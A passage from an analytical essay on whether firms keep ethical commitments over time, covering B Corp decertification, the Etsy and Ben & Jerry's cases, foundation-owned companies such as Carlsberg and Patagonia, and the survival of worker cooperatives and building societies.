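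### Why firms drop the label

Cao (2020), in *Losing Their Religion*, found that 34% of the certified companies on B Lab's list in April 2014 were no longer there in January 2017, an average loss of about 14% a year. Some of those companies had presumably closed or merged rather than given up certification.

Cao then analysed all 2,026 American companies that certified between May 2007 and December 2019. Larger companies were less likely to drop their certification, probably because recertifying is a smaller burden for them. Family-owned and woman-owned companies also stayed certified longer, which Cao attributes to their identification with the movement. A family can also keep a label that doesn't pay without persuading outside investors.

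Companies were also less likely to drop their certification if their state or industry had few other B Corps. A label helps a firm stand out only while few firms have it, so its commercial value may fall as rivals adopt it, much as new entrants used up the Fair Trade premium. These patterns are correlations, and a company can drop the certification without changing its conduct, as Dr. Bronner's said it would do.

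### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and listed on the stock market in 2015. It warned investors in its prospectus that losing the certification could harm its reputation. B Lab required certified companies to become benefit corporations where state law allowed it, and Delaware, where Etsy was incorporated, had allowed it since 2013. After listing, Etsy would have needed the holders of two-thirds of its shares to approve the change.

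In May 2017 Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of Etsy's shares, publicly called on the company to cut costs and consider a sale. Etsy replaced its chief executive that month and over the next few weeks announced cuts of more than a fifth of its staff. In November it said it would let its B Corp certification lapse because converting to a benefit corporation was complicated and untested for a public company. This was true, since Veeva's conversion was still more than three years away, but Etsy's new management also had little reason to ask impatient investors to vote on converting.

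The firm's revenue rose from $441 million in 2017 to $2.8 billion in 2024, and it remained independent. It also kept some of its environmental and social aims, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the emissions from its deliveries. But those aims were now public promises that its managers could withdraw, and no outside body checked them against a standard.

### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, no American state offered the benefit corporation form. The merger agreement instead created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled the company's finances and operations. Ben & Jerry's was no longer an independent firm, but the arrangement worked without a major public dispute for about two decades.

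According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), relations between Ben & Jerry's and its owner, Unilever, began to break down in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's chose to withdraw its products from the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The withdrawal was due to take effect at the end of 2022, but Unilever first sold the Israeli rights to the local licensee, which kept selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's board sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. Refusing to serve a market costs money, and Unilever prevented that refusal from taking effect.

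Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and President Trump, forcing out a chief executive who supported its activism, and failing to pay $4.5 million due under the settlement. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Ben & Jerry's changed owners during the case, when Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept just under 20% of it (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). In December 2025 Anuradha Mittal lost her position as chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accuses her of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair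 Fostered Toxic Culture*).

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of another. According to Inklebarger, the judge ruled that the merger agreement listed all the directors' powers and that suing on the company's behalf was not one of them. The directors can still challenge new rules on who may join the board, and can sue in their own names over the missed payments. The ruling prevented the people responsible for the social mission from bringing most of the case, but it did not establish that Unilever had respected that mission.

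They also depended on the owner for money. In July 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charitable arm, said it would close at the end of the year because Magnum had cut off its funding and evicted its three employees (Alfred, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*). Unilever had audited the foundation in 2025 and found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

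Some of the activism continues. Three new independent directors, with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech, joined the board in August (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). In September Ben & Jerry's urged Americans to vote (*Razz Up! For the 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). Encouraging people to vote offends few customers, but criticising the president could be expensive. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, says that Magnum is destroying the brand by preventing such criticism (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). Magnum replies that the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice".

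By October the founders were exploring a deal with an executive from the investment firm KKR to separate the brand from Magnum, according to KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*. Magnum has little financial need to sell. Its third-quarter revenue rose by 12.1% to €2.51 billion, according to *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum on 1 December, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026).

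### What a buyer will pay to end a commitment

A prosperous firm can be an especially attractive target for a buyer who would drop its ethical commitment. Suppose a listed benefit corporation is worth $1 billion and its commitment costs it $20 million a year in profit. If investors pay $15 for each dollar of annual profit, a buyer who plans to end the commitment can offer up to $300 million more than one who plans to keep it. Shareholders who would vote against abandoning the commitment may still accept an offer 30% above the market price. A founder who sold most of her shares when the firm went public can no longer stop them.

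After the purchase, the buyer owns all the shares, so it can vote alone to remove the public benefit from the charter, and no other shareholder is left to sue. A seller who wants the commitment to outlast the sale therefore needs a contract that gives someone outside the company the right to enforce it, and enforcement funding that the buyer does not control.

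## Companies owned by foundations

A founder who doubts that a contract will protect the firm after a sale can try to prevent the sale. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the Danish brewery Carlsberg, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls the company. Enough founders in northern Europe have done the same that researchers can compare their firms' survival with that of other firms. But these foundations usually preserve the company rather than any particular ethical restraint.

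### How the structure works

The founder gives a foundation enough shares to control the company and can't take them back. The foundation's charter sets out its purpose, which is usually both to look after the company and to give money to good causes. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, spends dividends from the brewery on scientific research. A foundation's board votes its shares and so chooses the company's directors. Most of these boards choose their own successors. Thomsen and Hansmann note in *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (2013) that the Carlsberg Foundation is an exception, because the Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its board.

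A hostile buyer can't win control by bidding for the other shareholders' shares, because the foundation holds most of the votes. The board could agree to sell, but the money would go to the foundation, and board members typically receive only a flat fee.

A public authority supervises the foundation. In Denmark, according to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), it can demand information, send in an auditor and even replace the board, though it rarely does. The board needs the authority's approval to change the charter. But the authority checks only whether the foundation obeys the law and its charter, and can't overrule a business decision.

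In Germany the states supervise foundations, and their rules differ. In Baden-Württemberg, a charitable foundation is tax-exempt only if it does not manage its company. Presumably for that reason, the Bosch foundation owns almost all of the engineering group's equity but has no votes, and a separate company controls the group.

Foundations control companies worth more than half of the Danish stock market, but such companies are very rare elsewhere. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen 2026), a research review written for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, gives a rough estimate of 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies worldwide, or 0.002% of the total. This rarity is only weak evidence that such firms fail in competition, because few are ever created. A founder has to give away most of a fortune and may have to disappoint their children.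 High taxes on private wealth once made this easier in Denmark, and far fewer owners there have transferred their companies to foundations since those taxes fell.

### How long the firms last

*Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish firms owned by foundations with about 50,000 other companies from 2003 to 2012, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. The foundations were steadier owners, in that the largest owner's stake varied less over the decade than at other firms, including family firms.

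The table shows other differences after adjusting for size, profitability, industry and year. The estimates apply to firms that made an operating profit the year before. Closures include some mergers as well as bankruptcies.

| Foundation-owned firms compared with | Equity as a share of assets | Managers leaving per year | Odds of closing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All other firms** | 11 points higher | 0.07 fewer | 36% lower |
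| **Other large firms** | 8 points higher | 0.08 fewer | 58% lower |
| **Family firms** | 6 points higher | 0.03 fewer | 29% lower (not significant) |

Danish records show that after an operating loss, managers left foundation-owned firms slightly more often than they left other firms. This is evidence against critics' worry that managers of foundation-owned firms answer to no real owner and so will keep their jobs however badly they perform. The difference from family firms was larger, perhaps because a foundation's board finds it easier to dismiss a manager than a family does to dismiss a relative.

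Survival curves, which estimate the share of firms that reach each age, show that about 30% of foundation-owned firms lasted beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms. Among firms that reached age 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest. These losses correspond to hazard rates of about 1.2% and 5.2% a year. If those rates never changed, a foundation-owned firm aged 30 could expect to last another 84 years and an ordinary one another 19. This difference doesn't establish that foundation ownership makes firms live four or five times as long.

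The paper's other results don't support so large an effect. In an average year 1.5% of the foundation-owned firms closed, compared with 2.8% of the others, so the others closed less than twice as often. Adjusting for size and profitability narrows the gap further, and the difference from family firms could easily be due to chance. The curve for foundation-owned firms is also based on few closures, since 394 firms closing at 1.5% a year would produce at most about 60 in a decade.

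The curves also have the same timing problem as certification studies. Founders typically set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that fail early are counted only among the other firms. Comparing only firms that are at least 30 years old removes much of this bias, but it can't show whether foundation-owned firms survived because of the foundation or because the business was strong.

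### Profit, risk and growth

Economic theory gives reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Nobody on the foundation's board profits from cutting costs, and no outside investor can buy the company and replace its managers. Thomsen and Hansmann tested this by comparing 121 such companies in Denmark, and in some calculations 21 in Sweden, with more than a thousand listed Nordic firms.

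Foundation-owned companies had a higher average return on assets than listed firms in general, but a lower one than the listed firms closest to them in size within the same industry. When Thomsen and Hansmann looked only at listed companies, those with foundation owners earned 10.2% and their closest matches 6.6%. Good matches were hard to find. Carlsberg's, for example, was a much smaller Finnish brewery. The safest conclusion is that foundation ownership didn't make these companies noticeably less profitable.

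Their profits also varied less from year to year in every comparison. Their sales grew more slowly in the simple comparisons, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for size, debt, industry and year. Another Danish study, which Thomsen reviews, found that foundation-owned companies grew 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, while others grew 6.7%. At those rates, sales over twelve years would rise by about three-quarters at foundation-owned companies and more than double at the others.

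The German results are less favourable. An early study found that foundation-owned firms were slightly more profitable, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation Owned Firms*, found slightly weaker financial performance than at matched firms. The foundation-owned firms employed more people for their size and financed themselves more cautiously, which would lower the return on the owners' capital even if the business were equally good. Investors also seem wary. Share prices of listed German companies rose when foundations announced cuts to their stakes, though they didn't fall significantly when foundations announced increases.

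A foundation's purpose may affect how well its firm performs. In *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, Block, Jarchow and colleagues found that firms owned by foundations that benefit the founding family were more profitable than firms owned by charitable foundations. They suggest that relatives watch the managers more closely. If so, the foundations most likely to have an ethical aim may be the less effective owners. But *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, an international study by Schröder and Thomsen (2025), found that firms owned by charitable foundations did at least as well as those owned by family foundations.

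Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, matched 204 foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with similar firms. Annual sales growth was 2.3 percentage points lower at the foundation-owned firms, while employment growth didn't differ significantly. The gap in sales growth was about 4 points among the fastest-growing firms and absent among the slowest. Foundation-owned firms therefore seem no more likely to shrink than others, but less likely to grow very fast. That could be a serious handicap in digital markets, where the firm that grows fastest may win nearly all the customers. Block and Fathollahi mention such markets as a reason to study growth, but their sample consists mainly of manufacturers, service firms and retailers.

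### Does the foundation make the difference?

Strong firms would end up with foundations even if foundations did nothing for them, because a founder whose company is failing has little to give away and a foundation needs a business that can fund most of its own growth. One Danish study compared companies before and after they changed to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't change. It found no significant effect on performance, which suggests that the foundations neither improved nor harmed these businesses, but it didn't test whether the businesses survived longer.

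Savings banks provide another test because the law created their foundations, so no founder had selected the strongest banks for foundation ownership. Denmark and Italy each split savings banks into an ordinary bank with shares and a foundation that held many of those shares. The results were much worse. Some of the Danish banks took excessive risks and failed in the financial crisis of 2008. Italian banks owned by foundations had more bad loans and less capital than other banks, and local politicians dominated many of the foundations' boards. Banks differ from other foundation-owned companies, such as breweries, and poor appointments may explain much of the Italian record. Still, these cases count against the idea that foundation ownership protects a company regardless of how strong it was at the start.

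Low debt could explain much of the difference in survival. Thomsen and colleagues' comparison of closures adjusts for size and profitability but not for debt, and they accept that low debt helps firms survive. In the Danish data, equity averages 52% of assets at foundation-owned firms and 42% at other firms. If two firms with these averages each had assets of £100 million, the foundation-owned firm could lose £10 million more than the other before its debts exceeded its assets.

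This would fit Dutta and Radner's model of firms that survive by building up reserves. The foundation could still matter, because an owner that can't spend the profits on itself may find it easier to leave them in the business. But a family that kept its debts equally low might get much of the same protection without giving the company away.

### What the charter protects

According to Thomsen and Hansmann, a typical charter requires the foundation to keep running the company in perpetuity, to the standard its founder achieved. Such a charter protects a brewery from a takeover, but it doesn't stop the brewery from selling stronger beer or advertising to heavier drinkers. The Carlsberg Foundation is committed to science, but it funds that work with profits from beer, which is different from refusing to earn profits on ethical grounds. If dropping a harmful product meant making smaller grants,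 a foundation might have its own reasons to keep the product.

As with a benefit corporation, supervision helps only to the extent that the charter is specific. If its only stated purpose is "to develop the company and support research", the authority has no grounds to object to a profitable product that the founder would have hated.

A charter that puts charity first may not keep a company independent, even if the donations continue. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, once owned a successful drug company, which later merged with its rival Glaxo. The trust is now purely charitable and finances a large part of Britain's privately funded research.

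Some evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies behave better in general. Thomsen reports in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that their environmental, social and governance scores were about 8 percentage points higher than those of conventional firms across 28 countries. They also kept up their environmental, social and governance work during the 2008 financial crisis, when many other firms cut back. However, a company can score well without giving up profitable business. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned firms were at least as profitable as their peers, which suggests that the average net cost of their good conduct is small.

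After Denmark extended parental leave in 2002, employees of foundation-owned firms increased their leave by 1.3 to 2 weeks more than employees of comparable family firms, according to Thomsen's 2026 review. The law gave both groups the same rights, so foundation-owned firms may have made leave easier to take.

Steen Thomsen, a professor in Copenhagen, has co-written much of this research, and foundations that own companies have helped to pay for it. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge money from the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, among others. This funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but the Danish results are important enough that independent teams should have checked them more than they have.

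### Patagonia and the American tax rule

Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, has a more explicit ethical purpose. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the whole company. All the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its environmental values. The other 98%, all nonvoting shares, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. As at Bosch, the body that receives most of the money doesn't control the company.

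The trust can veto changes to Patagonia's charter and choose its board, so a manager who wanted to drop the environmental purpose would need its consent. This makes the trust a full mission lock, but it still depends on the trustees' judgment, because they have to decide whether a profitable jacket does too much damage to sell. The Chouinard family also kept a role in guiding the trust. A few years under people close to Chouinard are little evidence of what later trustees would do if the company were losing money.

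The family could not simply have copied Carlsberg, because a US law of 1969 generally limits a private foundation, together with its donors and other insiders, to 20% of a company's voting shares. Suppose a foundation holds 60% of the votes in a $1 billion company, and the excess 40% is worth $400 million. According to Thomsen, the first penalty is 10% of the excess, or $40 million. If the foundation still hasn't sold the excess shares by the deadline, it owes a further 200% of their value, or $800 million.

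Congress worried that foundations were neglecting charity to run businesses, and that those businesses competed unfairly with firms whose owners paid tax. Critics replied that other rules already dealt with such abuses. The law nearly eliminated foundation ownership in the United States, though a charitable trust still controls the chocolate maker Hershey. In 2018 Congress added a narrow exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting shares, didn't buy them, and receive all its profits for charity. Patagonia doesn't rely on this exception, since neither the trust nor the Holdfast Collective is a private foundation under the tax rules.

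### Raising capital without losing control

A company owned by a foundation can raise more money by issuing shares, without the foundation losing control, if the foundation's shares carry extra votes. Suppose the foundation owns all 100 million shares, worth £10 each. If every share has one vote, the company can issue just under 100 million new shares, raising almost £1 billion, before the foundation loses its majority. If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each, the company can issue almost a billion one-vote shares and raise nearly £10 billion, and the foundation will keep control while owning only about 9% of the company.

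In Sweden, the Wallenberg foundations control the investment company Investor AB with more than half of the votes but only 23% of the capital. Many Danish foundations also used to rely on shares with unequal voting rights, but large investors in Denmark have refused to buy new issues of them in recent decades. This leaves Danish foundations with profits, loans and a limited number of ordinary shares to fund their companies.

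Foundation-owned companies can get loans comparatively easily. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies. According to Thomsen's 2026 review, the study found that those with foundation owners had better credit ratings and borrowed on better terms. Lenders may value the caution that makes these companies reluctant to borrow heavily.

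A shortage of capital can even make a company look more successful. Suppose it has two equally large projects, one returning 15% and the other 10%, and capital costs 7%. If it can afford only the first, it reports a return of 15%. Doing both would lower its return to 12.5% but make it more money in total. Thomsen and Hansmann doubt that this explains their results, because the most profitable foundation-owned companies were the ones with plenty of equity.

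The constraint matters little to a mature brewery that can pay for new equipment out of its profits, but much more to a young company that must multiply its capital within a few years, as the OpenAI Foundation's AI business has had to. Such a company may have to choose between growing more slowly than its rivals and giving outside investors a say in what it does.

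## Cooperatives and mutuals

The workers or customers who own a cooperative can vote to sell it and keep the money, whereas a foundation has no members to pay out. Cooperatives seem to survive about as well as other firms, although many economists expected them to fail, or to succeed and then turn into ordinary companies. Whether they stay cooperatives depends heavily on what the rules let members take out of the firm.

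### Votes, profit and capital

In a worker cooperative, the staff own the firm and each member has one vote, however much money they have put in. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) describes the Italian version, in which members who work in the firm must hold at least two-thirds of the votes. At least 30% of the profit goes into reserves that members can never withdraw, and members can receive much of the rest as a bonus on top of their wages. The law also limits the dividend on members' shares to 2.5 percentage points above the interest on a post office savings bond.

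A mutual is owned by its customers. A British building society, for example, belongs to its savers and borrowers, and it can use its profits to offer them better interest rates or to build up its reserves. Members who leave a building society or an Italian worker cooperative get back roughly what they put in, without a share of the reserves.

### Why economists expected failure

Cooperative members who can't take reserves with them when they leave have a reason to invest too little, which economists call the horizon problem. Suppose a machine costs a cooperative €100,000 and adds €15,000 a year to its profits for ten years. A member who will retire in five years bears her full share of the cost but gets only half the benefit, so she loses money if the cooperative buys it. An ordinary shareholder could sell her shares at a price that reflected the later profits.

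Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, reviews other reasons for pessimism about worker-managed firms. Lenders may fear that members will pay themselves high wages instead of repaying a loan. Members who invest their savings in the firm could lose their savings and their jobs at the same time. Investors can usually agree that they want profit, but workers may disagree about pay, effort and job security. If they settle on fairly equal pay, the most skilled may leave.

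A cooperative that avoids all these problems may still stop being a cooperative in practice. Pérotin, in *The Performance of Workers’ Cooperatives*, describes a theory of *degeneration*, in which hired staff gradually replace members. For example, a cooperative of 100 members might have €5 million a year left after all costs except pay, or €50,000 each, and be able to hire staff for €40,000 each. If 20 members retire and hired staff replace them, the other 80 share €4.2 million, or €52,500 each. Once only ten members remain, each receives €140,000, and the other 90 workers are hired staff.

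### Closures in Uruguay

Burdín tested the prediction that cooperatives fail, using Uruguayan social security records from January 1997 to July 2009. Every private firm has to register its staff, so Burdín could tell when each one opened and closed. The records cover 29,125 new firms in 112 industries. Burdín counted a cooperative as worker-managed only if it started with no more than one hired employee for every five members, which left 223. Of these, 40% closed during the period, compared with 53% of conventional firms.

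That comparison is unfair to conventional firms, because 84% of them started with fewer than six workers and very small firms close more often. Cooperatives must by law have at least six members. Burdín therefore left out all firms that started with fewer than six workers, and adjusted for starting size, average wage, industry and year of founding. The cooperatives' hazard rate for closure was then about 40% lower than that of conventional firms.

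Cooperatives also paid less tax, because Uruguay exempted them from the employer's payroll tax on members' wages. Many conventional firms had exemptions too, so Burdín calculated the tax each firm actually paid. After adjusting for this, he found that cooperatives' hazard of closing was 29% lower than conventional firms'.

If 5% of conventional firms closed each year, a 29% lower hazard would mean that 3.55% of cooperatives did. After ten years, about 60% of the conventional firms and about 70% of the cooperatives would still be trading. The 29% estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few cooperatives. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% lower to 49% lower, which would put the cooperatives' ten-year survival between 60% and 77%.

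The cooperatives' advantage was at least as large in Uruguay's boom of 2004 to 2007 as in its economic crisis of 1999 to 2002, when unemployment reached 17%. If the advantage came from members keeping hopeless businesses open because they had nowhere else to work, it should have been largest during the crisis.

The advantage came from services, where the hazard was 46% lower. In manufacturing and transport, cooperatives and conventional firms did not differ significantly. Service firms need less equipment, so this pattern fits the theory that cooperatives struggle to raise capital. It also limits what we can conclude from the study about industries where firms must invest heavily to compete.

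### Stable jobs and flexible pay

Cooperatives tend to cut pay in a downturn, while conventional firms cut jobs. Pérotin cites a study of plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest, in which cooperatives' pay rose and fell almost in proportion to the price of plywood. Their employment and hours hardly responded to the price. Studies in Italy and Uruguay found a similar contrast between the two kinds of firm.

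An ordinary employer would struggle to get staff to accept a pay cut, because they may suspect that the owners will keep the extra profit when business improves. Members of a cooperative decide for themselves what happens to that profit. The pay cut also helps the cooperative keep its experienced workers, who have more reason to learn skills that are useful only there.

In Burdín's data, differences in how much firms' workforces fluctuated accounted for about a third of the cooperatives' survival advantage. Differences in how much pay fluctuated accounted for none of it, and firms whose pay varied more were more likely to close. Flexible pay may still help cooperatives survive by allowing them to keep their staff. Firms in trouble also cut wages before they close, which would make variable pay look more dangerous than it is.

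Members may earn less in return for this stability. *Worker takeovers* (Dean, 2024) found that, once bought by their employees, failed Uruguayan companies survived longer than conventional firms and other worker-managed firms, but paid less than both. Benveniste compared Italian worker buyouts with similar firms that restructured in the same year under ordinary owners. Basic pay fell by about 9% after a buyout, though profit bonuses appear to have made up the difference. Productivity didn't fall significantly. Assets per worker were 21% lower, but this estimate is too imprecise to show whether members were investing too little.

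### Survival in other countries

Figures from other countries generally show cooperatives surviving at least as well as conventional firms. According to Pérotin, an average of 10% of French worker cooperatives closed each year between 1979 and 2002, compared with 11% of conventional firms. An older study she cites found larger gaps, but it compared slightly different years. Its yearly death rates were 6.9% for cooperatives and 10.0% for conventional firms in France, and 6.3% and 10.5% in Britain.

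Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, reviewed six studies from five countries and found that the risk to cooperatives usually peaks in the second or third year rather than the first, possibly because members' early enthusiasm carries them through the opening months. Long-term survival varied widely. Half of Israel's cooperatives were gone within four years, while the typical cooperative in Atlantic Canada lasted more than four times as long. The Israeli figure includes both cooperatives that closed and those that survived as conventional firms, giving up the cooperative commitment.

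The strongest challenge to this favourable picture is *Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms* (Mirabel, 2025), which matched French worker-owned firms with conventional firms that had similar starting capital, size and founders. Most of the worker-owned firms' survival advantage disappeared, although some remained in industries that need little capital or specialised knowledge. Burdín had no data on capital or founders, so part of the Uruguayan result may also be a selection effect. But Mirabel suggests that worker ownership may help a firm gather more resources at the start, a benefit that matching on those resources would hide.

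A cooperative's prospects also depend on how it begins. *Survival advantage of worker buyouts over newly created worker-owned firms*, a 2021 study of French firms, found that the hazard of failure was 32% lower when workers bought a sound company than when they started a new one. *Are policy measures effective in encouraging the creation of competitive employee-owned firms?* by Croce, Martí and Martín-López examined Spanish employee-owned firms set up under job-creation schemes and found that they had more trouble obtaining resources and did significantly worse in the long run than similar conventional firms.

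### Why there are so few

If cooperatives survive this well, competition can't easily explain why they are rare. Olsen estimates that Americans have founded only about 2,000 worker cooperatives since the late eighteenth century. A 2009 census found 223 still operating, with 2,380 workers between them. Numbers have since grown, but *2025 State of the Sector* (2026) still counts only 139 worker cooperatives and other democratic workplaces in New York, the state with the most.

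Capital is one obstacle to founding more worker-owned firms, because few workers have much wealth to invest or offer as security for a loan. *Do sunk costs nip worker-owned firms in the bud?* (Mirabel, 2025) found that in French manufacturing, such firms were most likely to appear where a business depends on costly skills and needs little equipment that would be hard to resell.

Risk makes the shortage of capital worse. Olsen calculates that founders can expect to recover their investment only if the firm's yearly return on capital is at least one divided by its expected life in years. Half of new American business establishments close within five years, so founders need a return of about 20% a year. An establishment that has survived five years can expect another twelve, which lowers the required return to about 8%. A lone entrepreneur needs the same return, but may be rich enough to spread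 her money across several investments.

An entrepreneur who starts a business alone keeps the whole reward. If a new business will bring its founders £1 million, she gets all of it, while each of twenty cooperative members gets £50,000. Somebody still has to recruit those members, get them to agree on rules and find a lender. Each of them would prefer that another member did this work, since all will benefit equally from it.

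Buying an existing firm avoids many of these obstacles, because its assets can secure the loan and its riskiest years are over. American tax law also rewards owners who sell to their employees. Olsen can't fully explain why so few of these sales create cooperatives. Thousands of American companies have instead used employee share plans, which usually give staff a financial stake without control.

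### Replacing members with hired staff

Degeneration has happened in some countries, but it isn't inevitable. Hired staff made up more than half the workforce of Israeli worker cooperatives after 1980, but Pérotin reports no sign of degeneration in France or Uruguay. When Burdín excluded the Uruguayan cooperatives that had come to rely heavily on hired staff, the survival advantage of the rest hardly changed, so degeneration doesn't explain it.

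The rules probably explain much of the difference between countries. French cooperatives must divide the workers' part of the profit among members and other employees on the same terms, so members gain little by replacing a member with a non-member. Uruguay withdraws tax advantages from cooperatives that hire too many non-members. Mondragon, a large group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, caps non-members' share of the workforce.

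### Cashing in the reserves

*Demutualisation* can end a mutual in a single vote. For example, if a building society with 100,000 members and £200 million in reserves converted to a bank and gave the members all the shares, each might receive £2,000. If it stayed mutual, better interest rates would save each member perhaps £50 a year. A member who expects to stay ten years would save £500, so she does better by voting to convert. Over fifty years the better rates would be worth £250 million to members, but most of the people who would benefit haven't joined yet and can't vote.

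The members who do vote may have contributed almost nothing to the reserves. In the 1990s, British savers known as carpetbaggers opened accounts with building societies in the hope of a payout. The Independent reports that when Northern Rock converted in 1997, nearly 900,000 investors each received shares worth £2,315. Prosser writes in *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers* that Nationwide narrowly defeated several attempts by its own members to convert it.

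The Building Societies Association lists ten societies that gave up mutual ownership between 1989 and 2000. Six of them, including Halifax, became banks with their own shareholders. Banks took over three others, and Halifax took over the tenth after its conversion.

| Society | Became a bank | How its independence ended | Years as an independent bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abbey National** | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 | 15 |
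| **Alliance & Leicester** | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 | 11 |
| **Halifax** | 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 | 4 |
| **Woolwich** | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 | 3 |
| **Northern Rock** | 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 | 10 |
| **Bradford & Bingley** | 2000 | The government nationalised its mortgages in 2008, and Santander took its savings business | 8 |

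All ten ended their commitment to member ownership when they converted or sold, and none of the six new banks was still independent by the end of 2008. Conversion did not necessarily make all of them fail. Woolwich, Halifax and Abbey National lost their independence in deals made before the financial crisis, and their shareholders may have been happy to sell. Several societies that stayed mutual also got into trouble and had to merge with stronger ones. But conversion made takeovers much easier and allowed managers to pursue faster growth with shareholders' money.

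### Removing the windfall

A mutual can protect itself by ensuring that its members gain nothing from a sale. From late 1997, Nationwide required new members to give any future conversion payout to charity, and other societies adopted similar rules. In the example above, a new member would keep none of the £2,000 and would still lose £50 a year if the society converted. The rule didn't bind existing members, so it became more effective as they left.

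Worker cooperatives in France, Italy and Mondragon have a rule, often called an *asset lock*, that if the firm closes, whatever remains of the shared reserves goes to another cooperative, a cooperative institution or a charity. Members of the American plywood cooperatives could sell their shares, which reduced the horizon problem (members' reluctance to fund investments whose returns come after they leave). But Pérotin notes that members of successful cooperatives with saleable shares often sold the whole company to a conventional owner.

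French cooperatives have invested at least as much as comparable conventional firms, although an asset lock could in theory make underinvestment worse, because members can never recover what they leave in the firm. France and Italy require cooperatives to reinvest part of their profits, and many reinvest far more than the minimum. Members who want secure jobs may have good reason to build up reserves even if they can't take the money when they leave.

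### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

Mondragon adds a form of insurance between firms. Its cooperatives pool part of their profits to help any that are struggling, and members who lose their jobs can move to another cooperative in the group. According to Pérotin, Mondragon has about 85,000 workers worldwide.

This support had limits for Fagor Electrodomésticos, a maker of household appliances that grew out of the group's first cooperative. Spain's housing crash cut demand for new kitchens, and Fagor had borrowed heavily to expand abroad. The other cooperatives had already given it a great deal of money, but in October 2013 the group refused to provide more and Fagor sought protection from its creditors. It employed about 5,600 people worldwide, around 2,000 of them in the Basque Country. Many of the Basque members found work in other Mondragon cooperatives or retired early, but they lost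 the capital they had put into the company. Hired workers at its foreign factories had no similar right to a transfer.

Pooling works best when losses are small and firms don't all suffer at once. If ten cooperatives each earn €10 million and put a fifth into a common fund, the fund collects €20 million a year, enough to cover one moderate loss. But if a recession halves profits at eight of the firms and the other two lose €15 million each, the fund collects only €8 million to cover €30 million in losses. The profitable firms must then let one of the others fail or put their own survival at risk.

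### Whom the commitments serve

Most of a cooperative's commitments benefit its own members. Job security, equal votes, profit bonuses and better savings rates may be admirable, but they do not commit the cooperative to treating outsiders ethically. Providing them can even harm outsiders. Pérotin reports that after the 2008 financial crisis Mondragon cut 10,000 jobs and laid off large numbers of non-members, although some members also took pay cuts.

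Other cooperative rules do require members to give something up for other people. Sharing profits equally with hired staff costs members money every year. An asset lock costs them a windfall by keeping the reserves for future workers or a charity. These rules have lasted best where the law or the wider group enforces them.

A refusal to serve harmful customers would usually have no such protection, since the members who bear its cost could vote to end it. Suppose a cooperative of 100 workers turns away business that would bring in €200,000 a year in profit. Each member gives up €2,000 a year, which may be a serious sacrifice for someone living on a single wage. In a recession, members may have to vote on whether to keep making that sacrifice just after cutting their own pay to save their jobs.

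## Why some industry codes last and others collapse

When a single firm turns customers away on principle, its rivals can serve them. An industry code deals with this by binding the rivals too. In the six-firm Cournot market described earlier, a firm that adopted the restraint alone sold nothing. If all six adopt it, the price rises to about 57 and each firm earns 51, so nobody is driven out. But the firms have a reason to give up the code together, because each would earn 73 without it. Each also has a reason to cheat, because a firm that secretly dropped the restraint while the others carried on as before would earn about 147.

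### When a firm keeps to a code

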